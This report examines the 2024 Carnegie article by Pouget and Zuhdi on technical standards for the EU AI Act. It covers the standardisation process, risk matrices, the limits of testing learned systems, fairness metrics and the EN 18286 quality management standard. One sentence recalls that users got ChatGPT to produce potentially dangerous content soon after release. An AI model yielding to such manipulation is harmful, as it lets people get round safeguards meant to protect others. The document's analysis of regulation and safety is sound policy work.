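# Carnegie's 2024 assessment of technical standards for the EU AI Act

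## What the AI Act leaves to technical standards

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* is an article by Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi, published on 5 March 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. It examines the technical standards that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on the safety of AI products. Pouget worked on technology and international affairs at Carnegie. Zuhdi is a consultant on software quality and regulation who came to AI from medical devices, and the article's method reflects that background. The two compared AI standards with those in established sectors (medical devices, machinery and conventional software) and concluded that the AI standards were incomplete and immature by comparison. Bringing them up to the same quality would be difficult, they argued, because the technology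 is new and complex and because the Act covers harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy as well as physical injury.

That is a judgement about what the standards contained and how hard it would be to improve them. Pouget and Zuhdi did not track the timetable of the committee drafting the European standards or give a date by which it would finish. The committee has since missed its delivery dates, which the article did not forecast. Its only figures on time are general: standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update. It gives these figures in a recommendation about general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as large language models), as a reason for standards organisations to consider technical reports, which are quicker to produce.

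### How the law and the standards divide the work

The Act follows the "New Approach" that EU product law has used since 1985. Legislators set only the essential requirements, the broad duties that a product must meet, and leave the technical detail to European standards. Engineers can then revise the detail as the state of the art advances, without legislators having to change the requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described this approach in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies and had asked in September 2025 how AI standards are developed.

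The AI Act's essential requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are systems used for purposes the Act regulates strictly, such as hiring, education or medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops a system and places it on the EU market. A provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

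Pouget and Zuhdi picked out two phrases that show how much the Act leaves open. A high-risk system must be one that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (humans), and the data behind it must have "appropriate statistical properties". Suppose a firm sells a system that ranks job applicants. A recruiter who can see the ranking and overrule it may be overseeing the system effectively, or she may also need to see the reasons for each score or have enough time per applicant to disagree with it. To assess the data, the firm could measure the share of women in its training set, the error rate for each age group, or how closely its past applicants resemble next year's. A standard could settle questions that these phrases leave open, for example by listing which properties are worth measuring in which contexts.

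The openness is deliberate. The Act makes the provider responsible for judging how risky its product is through a risk management system, an organisational practice of finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout design and development. The assessed risk then determines what level of oversight counts as "effective". But the provider still has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide that Pouget began and the other two updated in 2025, discusses this decision. Article 9 of the Act requires someone to judge the residual risk "acceptable", and a standard could specify acceptable to whom, who should make the judgement and with what techniques. They note that food safety experts can often settle such a matter with a number, such as a maximum concentration of lead that a laboratory can test for. They think AI experts are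 unlikely to arrive at similar numbers, so following an AI standard will probably still take expert judgement.

If so, the people who write the standards decide more than engineering details. The European Ombudsman observed that drafters of the AI standards must also make "broader discretionary choices" about how much safety and protection of rights is enough.

### What a provider gains by following a standard

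A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. It acquires legal effect once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A provider who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities and courts assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. A regulator who doubts the product has to show that it fails the law.

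Under the Act's current wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements in question. A company that follows a standard on logging therefore gets no presumption that it meets the requirements on data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires each standard to include an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirement it omits or covers only in part. The decision also calls, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria". A requirement is objectively verifiable when different assessors can check it and reach the same answer. Otherwise the presumption would be of little use, because a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether the provider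 had followed a clause.

### Six steps from request to citation

A standard goes through six steps before it has this effect: request, drafting, enquiry, formal vote, publication and citation. So far one standard under the Act, EN 18286, has reached citation. It covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires providers to have.

The Commission begins with a standardisation request, a formal order that sets the scope of the standards and a delivery date. It refines a draft with the standards organisations and other interested parties, and representatives of EU governments have to approve the result. The organisations may refuse a request, though according to Pouget and colleagues they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the date. For AI the Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation.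 Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They accepted a request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and the Commission replaced it in June 2025 to match the final law and set a new deadline. The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
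- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act

All ten concern high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead, and following it brings no presumption of conformity.

JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's work for officials of the member states, reports that participants come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who must keep working drafts confidential and reach consensus before a draft can advance. Commission officials attend as observers, and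 seven had registered by the time of the reply to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do no drafting.

The experts normally build on international standards where they can, which saves work and avoids barriers to trade. For the quality management requirements in Article 17, the Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems that had existed since 2023. It concluded that the standard used a different understanding of "risk" and had a different overall objective, so JTC 21 had to write a new one.

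When a working group has a complete draft, the national standards bodies hold an enquiry, in which they invite comments from anyone with an interest in their own countries and vote on the draft. The draft of EN 18286 reached this stage on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*. National comments often conflict, and the working group has to find a compromise or reject some of them, at the risk that a disappointed country will vote against the draft later. Very negative comments can send a draft back for rewriting and a second enquiry. The group can also drop the disputed material, but the standard may then cover less than the Commission asked for.

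The national bodies then hold a formal vote to accept or reject the revised text, with only minor edits allowed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up JTC 21's work on AI standards. Under these measures, a draft that wins its enquiry vote may be published without a separate formal vote (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

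CEN and CENELEC publish the accepted standard and usually sell it. They published EN 18286 in July 2026, and in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) they promised companies a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17. Charging for such texts is contentious because they help define what a law requires. On 5 March 2024, the same day Carnegie published its article, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only to standards it has cited, so drafts remain closed to the public.

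The Commission decides whether to cite a standard. Its officials compare the published standard with the request and with the Act, using a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. The Commission can hire outside consultants for this in other fields, but it has kept the work in-house for AI. If satisfied, it adopts an implementing act and publishes the reference. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the reference.

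### Complying without a standard

Standards are voluntary. A provider that ignores them, or has none to follow, can work from the text of the Act with help from lawyers, handbooks or industry guides, but none of these brings a presumption of conformity. The firm with the ranking system would have to decide for itself what effective oversight means, document its reasoning, and be ready to defend it before an authority that might interpret the phrase differently. The duty applies even without a standard, although late standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

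The Commission can also fill a gap itself by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules that carry the same presumption. *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. In addition, there must be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none expected there within a reasonable period. Common specifications are more binding than harmonised standards, because a provider who departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, while Article 40 places no such burden on a provider who departs from a standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power at that stage, though it might issue guidance.

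Missing standards can change the assessment procedure as well as the evidence. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and education, the provider assesses its own system. Article 43, as reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lets providers of biometric systems choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products independently before they are sold in the EU. A similar condition applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, some of which let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, preserves that option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications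 covering all the Act's requirements for the system itself. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it covers how the provider runs its organisation.

A notified body that receives such a system without a standard to check it against has to apply the words of the Act directly. It must judge for itself whether the oversight is effective and the data appropriate, and another notified body could reasonably disagree. Market surveillance authorities, the mostly national regulators who check products already on sale and can have them withdrawn, later face the same problem. The Commission's AI Office has this role for some systems, such as those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Without a cited standard, these authorities have no presumption of conformity to overcome, but they also have no agreed criteria to apply. Pouget and Zuhdi expected that if precise standards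 proved hard to write, more would depend on regulators and auditors who know the technology well enough to ask the right questions, and they urged the EU to fund that expertise in both groups.

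## Carnegie's case that AI standards were immature

Pouget had earlier been more pessimistic. In *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, a January 2023 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Pouget (2023) warned that writing adequate technical standards for AI "may well be an impossibility". His reason was that neural networks, the programs behind most recent advances, learn their behaviour from data, and engineers did not know how to make them reliably respect safety and rights or how to test whether they did. For example, a network trained to identify objects can learn to recognise the backgrounds instead. Users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although leading researchers had worked to prevent it. Pouget argued that the problem was a lack of known tests rather than developers skipping them, so a standards committee had none to write down.

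He described three possible outcomes:

- The standards organisations write weak standards that rely on imperfect tests, and dangerous systems reach the market. Pouget thought this might be the likeliest result if the EU left the work entirely to organisations with large industry interests.
- The standards are too vague to help, or nobody finishes them in time. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities then decide case by case, slowly, expensively and inconsistently.
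- The EU accepts that some complex systems cannot meet the essential requirements and keeps them off the market until engineers understand them better.

He made some allowance for narrow, low-risk uses, where imperfect tools and application-specific standards could be enough.

Pouget and Zuhdi make a more moderate claim in the 2024 article. They call the task difficult, not impossible, and recommend ways to carry it out. Their claim is also easier to defend, because they need only show that makers of medical devices get guidance that providers of AI systems do not. They compare the guidance on assessing risks and on reducing them.

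### Scoring an injury and scoring discrimination

A manufacturer in an established sector starts by listing hazards, the ways its product could cause harm through use or misuse. It then gives each hazardous situation a severity and a likelihood. In the example that Pouget and Zuhdi give, harm is significant if it means serious injury, permanent impairment or death. It is moderate if a minor injury needs medical or surgical treatment, and negligible if there is no injury or only temporary discomfort. Harm is very likely if it happens frequently or always, possible if it will probably happen a few times in the system's lifetime, and unlikely if it is rare. The manufacturer's risk acceptability policy then determines what to do about each combination. A simple policy might look like this:

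| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Reduce further | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Acceptable | Reduce further | Unacceptable |
| Negligible | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce further |

Suppose a hospital pump uses AI to set the dose of a drug. An overdose could kill, so the severity is significant. If the manufacturer expects a few overdoses in the pump's lifetime, the likelihood is "possible" and the risk is unacceptable. The manufacturer adds a valve that physically limits the flow, which makes an overdose rare and moves the risk to the "reduce further" cell. If the manufacturer can't reduce the risk any more, it has to show that its safeguards match the state of the art and that the pump's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Clinical literature and long-established practice help it make that case. After the sale, it keeps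 monitoring the pump and revises its estimates if they prove too low.

If a system that ranks job applicants scores women below equally qualified men, nobody is injured, so the severity is negligible on a scale based on injury. That is plainly wrong, and the provider needs another scale. It might count one lost interview as moderate harm, or treat the exclusion of thousands of women across many employers as significant. Likelihood is just as unclear, because the bias affects every ranking but changes the outcome for only some applicants, few of whom could prove it. Depending on these choices, the same defect could be in the "reduce further" cell or the "unacceptable" one. Comparing risks and benefits is also harder, because the employer gets the benefit while the applicants bear the harm.

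Existing guidance leaves these choices to the provider. Pouget and Zuhdi examined ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three require an organisation to document the consequences of risks and to set criteria for accepting them, but none gives meaningful guidance on how to do so for fundamental rights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre noted in a 2023 study that ISO/IEC 23894 concerns risks to the organisation, while the Act concerns risks from a product to other people. A provider could therefore follow the standard carefully and still measure severity by its own losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit.

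Mature sectors have not solved this problem either. Medical device rules encourage manufacturers to include diverse groups in clinical studies, but Pouget and Zuhdi acknowledge that these rules lack specific, actionable requirements and exist because disparities affect patients physically. American employment law has a more precise precedent. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, federal guidelines from 1978 set out how to measure pass rates by group, what threshold signals a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. The guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests and do not fully fit AI systems, but they show that rule-makers can specify how to measure discrimination. Deciding how much disparity to accept also requires authority that the European standards organisations did not think they had.

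### Safety levels and the entry on AI

Once a company knows which risks are too high, it reduces them in a set order. It first makes the design safer, for example by rounding the edges of a surgical instrument. It then adds protective measures, such as guards on a machine or encryption for sensitive data. Last, it tells users about the risks that remain.

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, shows how exact guidance on protective measures can be. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, based on the risk a failure would pose, and its tables show which techniques to use at each level. The levels also have numerical targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives the tolerable rate of hazardous failures at level 4, the strictest, as below 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function, or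 less than one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous operation. The car industry and makers of medical software have similar schemes.

Common specifications for diagnostic tests, which the Commission wrote under another law, are equally precise. Those for HIV tests, for example, set the number of experiments, who carries them out (laypeople or experts), the results to record, and the threshold for acceptance, so compliance can be verified objectively.

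The tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 list AI as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), this is because AI can make it harder to show that software meets its specification, has no built-in design faults, behaves predictably, and has a design that engineers can understand and test. The same paper found similar restrictions on AI in standards for nuclear plants and aircraft. The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, did not prohibit AI, but it did not mention it either.

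Pouget and Zuhdi describe this entry as a recommendation against AI in safety-critical systems, but it covers only AI used for "fault correction", meaning AI that corrects faults in a system. *AI at work* (2021) points out that the standard neither recommends nor discourages this use at level 1. The standard does not cover learning systems at all. The entry is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had assessed modern machine learning and rejected it. It better supports the article's main complaint, that a developer who consulted the leading standard on software safety would find almost nothing about how to make a learned system safe.

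The international standards bodies have begun to fill that gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that the entry in IEC 61508 is under review. When the Carnegie article appeared, the same bodies had also announced ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification that would set requirements for AI in safety functions. They use technical specifications when a subject is still too uncertain for a full standard.

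### The Joint Research Centre's review of eight documents

To assess AI-specific standards, Pouget and Zuhdi relied on the Joint Research Centre's study. They reported that all eight standards in it had middling or poor "maturity and level of detail", and that almost all would make compliance hard to assess. The study's own assessment is more favourable.

Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed eight documents from the IEEE, an international engineering association. Five were standards or draft standards, and three were sets of certification criteria for AI systems. Two experts assessed each document independently with a common questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. They considered how well the document covered AI, whether it applied across sectors, how mature and detailed it was, how easily a provider could demonstrate compliance, what it left out, and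 how it fitted with other standards. A green circle marked a strong match with the Act's needs, an orange square a partial match, and a red triangle a possible misalignment.

The experts also scored how much of each relevant article of the Act a document covered, and in what depth. A score of 1 meant full coverage with the ideal level of detail. These were the highest scores:

| Requirement in the Act | Highest score | Document |
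|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | 0.75 | IEEE P7001, draft on transparency |
| Data governance | 0.60 | IEEE P7003, draft on bias |
| Risk management | 0.56 | IEEE 7000, on ethical design, and IEEE P7003 |
| Human oversight | 0.56 | Accountability certification criteria |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0.50 | IEEE P2841, on evaluating deep learning |
| Transparency to users | 0.38 | Transparency certification criteria |
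| Quality management | 0.38 | Accountability and bias certification criteria |

The symbols measured how well each document fit the Act, and many of the documents were older than the Commission's first proposal for it. A middling rating therefore did not mean that a standard was poor for its own purpose. Soler Garrido and colleagues called all the standards they reviewed "mature", although they noted that some sections of the bias draft were still undeveloped. They recommended that European drafters use several of the documents, and warned readers not to rely on the scores alone.

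Their comments do support Carnegie's concern about what the standards contained. An assessor could easily check whether a company had followed the process in IEEE 7000, but the company chose which ethical values to apply, so it could comply fully and still miss the risks the Act addresses. The certification criteria used words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and left much of the scoring to individual assessors.

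The sample was also narrow, since all eight documents came from one organisation and JTC 21 works mainly from international ISO and IEC standards. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) later examined the standards on JTC 21's own list and found that they partly covered the Act's requirements. The committee already planned European standards for many of the gaps. Together, the two studies show that in 2023 the drafters had useful material but no complete set of standards for the Act.

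The IEEE's transparency standard is detailed but can still leave a provider uncertain. The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, sets five measurable tiers of transparency for each group concerned, such as users, auditors and the public. In the draft that the Joint Research Centre reviewed, the first two tiers for users required documentation and interactive training material, and higher tiers required the system to explain its behaviour. An assessor can check which tier a product has reached, but Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the tiers are not linked to a risk assessment. The provider of the hiring system therefore cannot tell whether it needs tier two or tier four.

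The higher tiers are also a problem because researchers disagree about what counts as a good explanation. Soler Garrido and colleagues quote a draft international specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, according to which it remains unknown for several methods whether the explanation reflects how the system reached its decision. A recruiter could therefore receive a clear but wrong explanation of why an applicant ranked low.

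### The limits of testing a learned system

Pouget and Zuhdi argue that AI standards are vague because of how the technology works. Engineers can divide conventional software into parts, check each part against its specification, and then check that the parts work safely together. They cannot do this with most machine learning systems, which the article compares to the human body rather than an engine. Nobody designed their internal workings by hand, so developers have to judge the systems mainly by testing their behaviour.

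ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, explains why this gives weaker assurance. Training data takes the place of a written specification, so there are no separate statements of intended behaviour to check. A developer may want a car to detect every pedestrian, but must still work out what that includes, such as a person in a wheelchair. New training data that corrects one failure can also change how the system handles other risks, whereas engineers usually design the safeguards in conventional software not to interfere with one another. Testers also cannot use the program's structure to decide which test cases would cover it. After release, real-world conditions can drift away from the training data.

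Testing alone can establish little at the strictest safety levels. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁸, the limit for level 4, a tester needs at least ln(20)/10⁻⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three years, and the result might not hold after retraining or a change in conditions. Conventional software could not pass such a trial in practice either, so its developers also rely on evidence from its design, which a learned system lacks.

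When the article appeared, engineers still disagreed about what could replace that evidence. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) identified a "gap" in showing that AI meets conventional good practice and found no generally agreed norms for filling it. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) called the verification of machine learning in safety-critical applications an open question.

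A later paper, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), proposes a way around the problem: pairing a learned component, such as the one that detects obstacles for a self-driving car, with a simpler monitor that engineers can formally verify. If the monitor detects a dangerous condition, a separate mechanism brings the car to a safe state. This can make the car safer without anyone having to prove that the learned component is correct. But it requires a danger that a simple program can recognise and a safe state to fall back on. The hiring system has neither, because discrimination may show only in the pattern across many applicants, and switching the system off does not restore the interviews that applicants have already lost.

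The car industry also has a newer specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person. In rail, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reported in September 2026 that operators did not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, and that current standards did not fully address AI. Carnegie's technical argument has therefore held up in these fields, although engineers now have better ways to limit the damage when a learned component fails.

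Pouget and Zuhdi urged the standards organisations to write narrower standards that specify which technologies, learning methods and uses they cover, because a test for a translation service may be useless for image recognition in a car. Standards for each sector could then include the safeguards that suit it. For instance, an explanation of an AI system's output may be essential in a hiring decision, but emergency medical staff may have no time to read one.

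### General-purpose models

General-purpose models make each of these problems worse. Pouget and Zuhdi identify three difficulties, one of which is that these models have no fixed purpose. Conventional risk management starts from an intended use, but the same model can give medical advice or conduct a job interview, and each use calls for different requirements. Without a particular use to assess, developers fall back on generic risks such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, which are hard to turn into checks that an assessor can verify.

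General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. Their training data is too large and varied to scrutinise, similar inputs can produce very different outputs, and they produce false statements that sound confident. The article contrasts them with AI medical devices, 240 of which were approved for the European market between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them for radiology. No standards covered the AI in these devices, but regulators could still judge most of them because each did a narrow task and had learned from a well-defined dataset. The example shows that regulators can sometimes manage without AI standards, but a general-purpose model has neither a narrow task nor a small dataset.

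Developers have also not agreed on the state of the art, which the Act expects them to apply when they reduce risks. The Commission takes the term to mean established and proven techniques, not the latest experimental research. But the safety policies that the UK government collected from leading AI companies for its 2023 summit showed no consensus on the right approach. Pouget and Zuhdi ask whether any proven technique was good enough yet.

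Much of Pouget and Zuhdi's advice concerns downstream developers, which build products on someone else's model. Safety standards are usually written for developers that control the data, the design and the testing, but a firm that builds a hiring system on a general-purpose model controls little of this. Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that the model's developer provide a standard set of information, including details of the training data, possible biases and performance. They also wanted criteria to help downstream firms evaluate a model before using it in a high-risk product. Their precedent is IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, which requires manufacturers to assess any ready-made software they include. If the supplier has not documented that software adequately, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and testing.

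The EU has not yet turned this advice into standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission still directs providers to the Code of Practice and likens its role to that of a harmonised standard, although the Code brings no presumption of conformity.

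## Who should decide what harm to rights is acceptable

Before selling a hiring system, its provider has to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If neither the Act nor a standard sets a limit, the provider decides alone, with a commercial interest in the result. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the European Commission to step in. Consumer and digital rights groups wanted to keep such decisions within democratic politics. Two researchers at Télécom Paris argued that only a judge can make them. Two standards specialists suggested that a standard could at least prescribe a sound way of reaching a judgement.

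### The Commission, the legislature or a judge

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights. Courts usually decide how serious a breach is and what might justify it, and Pouget and Zuhdi noted that the answers often vary between the EU's legal systems. CEN and CENELEC felt they lacked the expertise and authority to set thresholds, so Pouget and Zuhdi looked to the Commission, whose guidance they thought might carry the most legitimacy. The Commission could define levels of severity for breaches of each right and combine them with likelihood, as manufacturers do for physical injuries. It could work with civil society to set the limits of acceptable risk. All of this could be done in guidelines or in common specifications.

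ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, also thought that standards bodies should not decide. Pouget and Zuhdi quote the two organisations' argument that decisions with severe implications for people's rights "need to remain within the remit of the democratic process", with support from experts on equality and on the social effects of technology.

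Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, explains why the AI Act makes this difficult. EU product law is supposed to leave political choices to EU institutions and technical ones to standards bodies. The law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so engineers only have to work out how to meet them. The proposed AI Act instead asked for an "appropriate level of accuracy" in biometric identification, which left a committee or a company to set the level. Galvagna recommended more funding for civil society groups to join the drafting, but doubted that their presence would supply the missing political and legal guidance. She therefore also proposed common specifications and a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoided. Her remedy is close to Carnegie's, though her evidence came from a small number of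 interviews. Neither proposal would return the decision to the elected legislature, since both rely on the Commission, the EU's executive.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a judge's decision. This more basic objection applies to the Commission as much as to a standards committee. One of Gornet and Maxwell's examples is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Critics using one measure of fairness accused it of penalising African-Americans, while its maker used another measure and found it fair.

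Both findings can be correct. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group will reoffend but only 20 in the second. In each group it identifies 80 percent of future reoffenders, and 80 percent of its "high risk" labels are right. It labels 50 people in the first group as high risk, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The groups fare equally on these two measures, but the program wrongly labels 20 percent of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended (10 of 50) and only 5 percent in the second (4 of 80). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, it cannot equalise all three measures. People who chose one of them for a standard would be deciding whose errors mattered most.

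Gornet and Maxwell find the same problem in facial recognition. A false match can lead the police to accuse an innocent person, while a false non-match can shut someone out of a service, so the error to minimise depends on the use. They would let standards define the available measures and a common method for calculating them. Regulators and judges would decide which measure suits a case, how much unfairness to tolerate and how to trade fairness against performance. They argue that a fixed threshold would amount to an accepted level of discrimination, and that a company could stop improving its system once it was "fair enough".

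Their position creates a practical problem for the provider, who has to decide before the first applicant uses the system, while a judge normally rules after someone has complained. Common measures would give the judge better evidence but wouldn't settle whether the provider should release the product. Gornet and Maxwell accept that this fits poorly with harmonised standards, which are meant to signal compliance, and they doubt that such standards are desirable for fundamental rights at all.

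In the 2025 version of the guide by Pouget and colleagues, Holtman and Emborg suggest how a standard could help with that earlier decision. It could call for a team that knows the application, what society expects of it and the state of the art in AI. It could also explain when and how to consult the people affected, and which risks a competent practitioner should already know about. They think the Act covers too many different products, and AI has too short a history, for a standard to set numerical limits like those used in food safety.

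A good procedure can still produce a bad result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that a company can "tick all the boxes" and still cause the harm. He was speaking in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged in the same investigation that standards tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. An assessor can check who sat on the provider's panel and what it recorded more easily than whether its conclusion was right, though the record at least gives a regulator reasoning to challenge.

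### What a 20 percent threshold would measure

Pouget and Zuhdi write that the Commission could, for example, require further investigation when a system that performs job evaluations shows a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between protected groups, such as men and women. The threshold might be much lower for access to medical services.

Suppose the hiring system gives men an average score of 60 and women an average of 48. The 12-point gap is 20 percent of the men's average but 25 percent of the women's. If the rule applies only to disparities above 20 percent, a provider that divides by 48 has a disparity to investigate, but one that divides by 60 does not.

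The provider could also change the result without changing any applicant's rank. If it adds 40 points to every score, the averages become 100 and 88, and the gap shrinks to 12 percent of the men's average.

Average scores don't show who gets an interview, either. If the original scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50, about 75 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women get an interview. The women's rate is 40 percent lower. With a pass mark of 70, the rates are about 25 and 7 percent, and the women's rate is 72 percent lower. The American guidelines of 1978 compare pass rates, which removes the problem of the scale, but the result then depends on the employer's pass mark, which the provider may not control.

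The word "consistent" needs a definition too. With ten men and ten women and the same spread of scores, a system that favours neither group would still produce a gap of at least 12 points by chance in about 7 percent of comparisons. A usable rule would have to state how many applicants to count, or how often the gap must recur.

Even a precise definition would not justify a threshold of 20 percent rather than 5 or 30. Pouget and Zuhdi use the figure only as an illustration and give no reason for it. Justifying a threshold would require facts about the job, which supports Gornet and Maxwell's point about context. A large gap on a test of lifting strength might be defensible for warehouse work, while even a small gap on the same test would be hard to defend for office work.

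Their objection to thresholds has less force against this proposal, because a gap that reaches Carnegie's number triggers an investigation, but smaller gaps are not automatically acceptable. Much depends on the number's legal form, which Pouget and Zuhdi leave open. If it were in a common specification, which carries a presumption of conformity, a provider with a 19 percent gap could argue that it had followed the specification and that a regulator must presume its system lawful. The trigger would then start to work as a limit below which gaps are treated as acceptable. Guidelines carry no such presumption, so they are a safer place for the number.

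### What the first finished standard covers

EN 18286, the only AI Act standard that the Commission has cited so far, is about procedures. The draft that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), treats quality as compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers. Its clauses cover a provider's whole organisation:

- identifying the legal requirements and planning how to meet them
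- assigning responsibilities and making sure that staff are competent
- controlling design, testing, data and suppliers
- managing changes to the system and monitoring it after sale
- reporting serious incidents and correcting failures

According to its introduction, the draft sets explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights and how to estimate the risk and impact for the people affected. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements. None of the draft's headings mentions a limit on harm to rights, and a quality management standard would be unlikely to set one. CEN-CENELEC describes the published version as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation.

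For the hiring provider, this means having an organised way to find the 12-point gap, make someone responsible for it and record the response. Article 9, on risk management, separately covers whether the gap is acceptable. EN 18286 supports Article 17, so following it would not create a presumption that the provider had judged the gap correctly under Article 9. The standards work finished so far is closest to Holtman and Emborg's approach.

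Procedures also involve choices about values. An expert who worked on both the international and the European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The expert also said that large technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management requirements. JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line, keep what fitted European law and depart from the rest. The dispute was over whose losses a provider should count, which matters even in a standard that sets no limits on harm.

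JTC 21 has assigned the standard on AI risk management to the working group that developed EN 18286. The European Commission has not cited the risk management standard, so no harmonised standard yet gives a provider a presumption that its remaining risk to rights is acceptable. Under the Commission's checklist, drafters must avoid wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices and must also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is difficult to meet both demands, because providers can choose their own meaning if a standard leaves "acceptable" undefined, but a standard that sets an acceptable level of discrimination comes close to interpreting the law.

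The Commission had not filled the gap itself when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026. It said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. It was considering guidance to make up for late standards, but its reply did not mention severity levels or thresholds for particular rights. This falls short of Carnegie's proposal that the Commission decide these matters because a standards committee should not.

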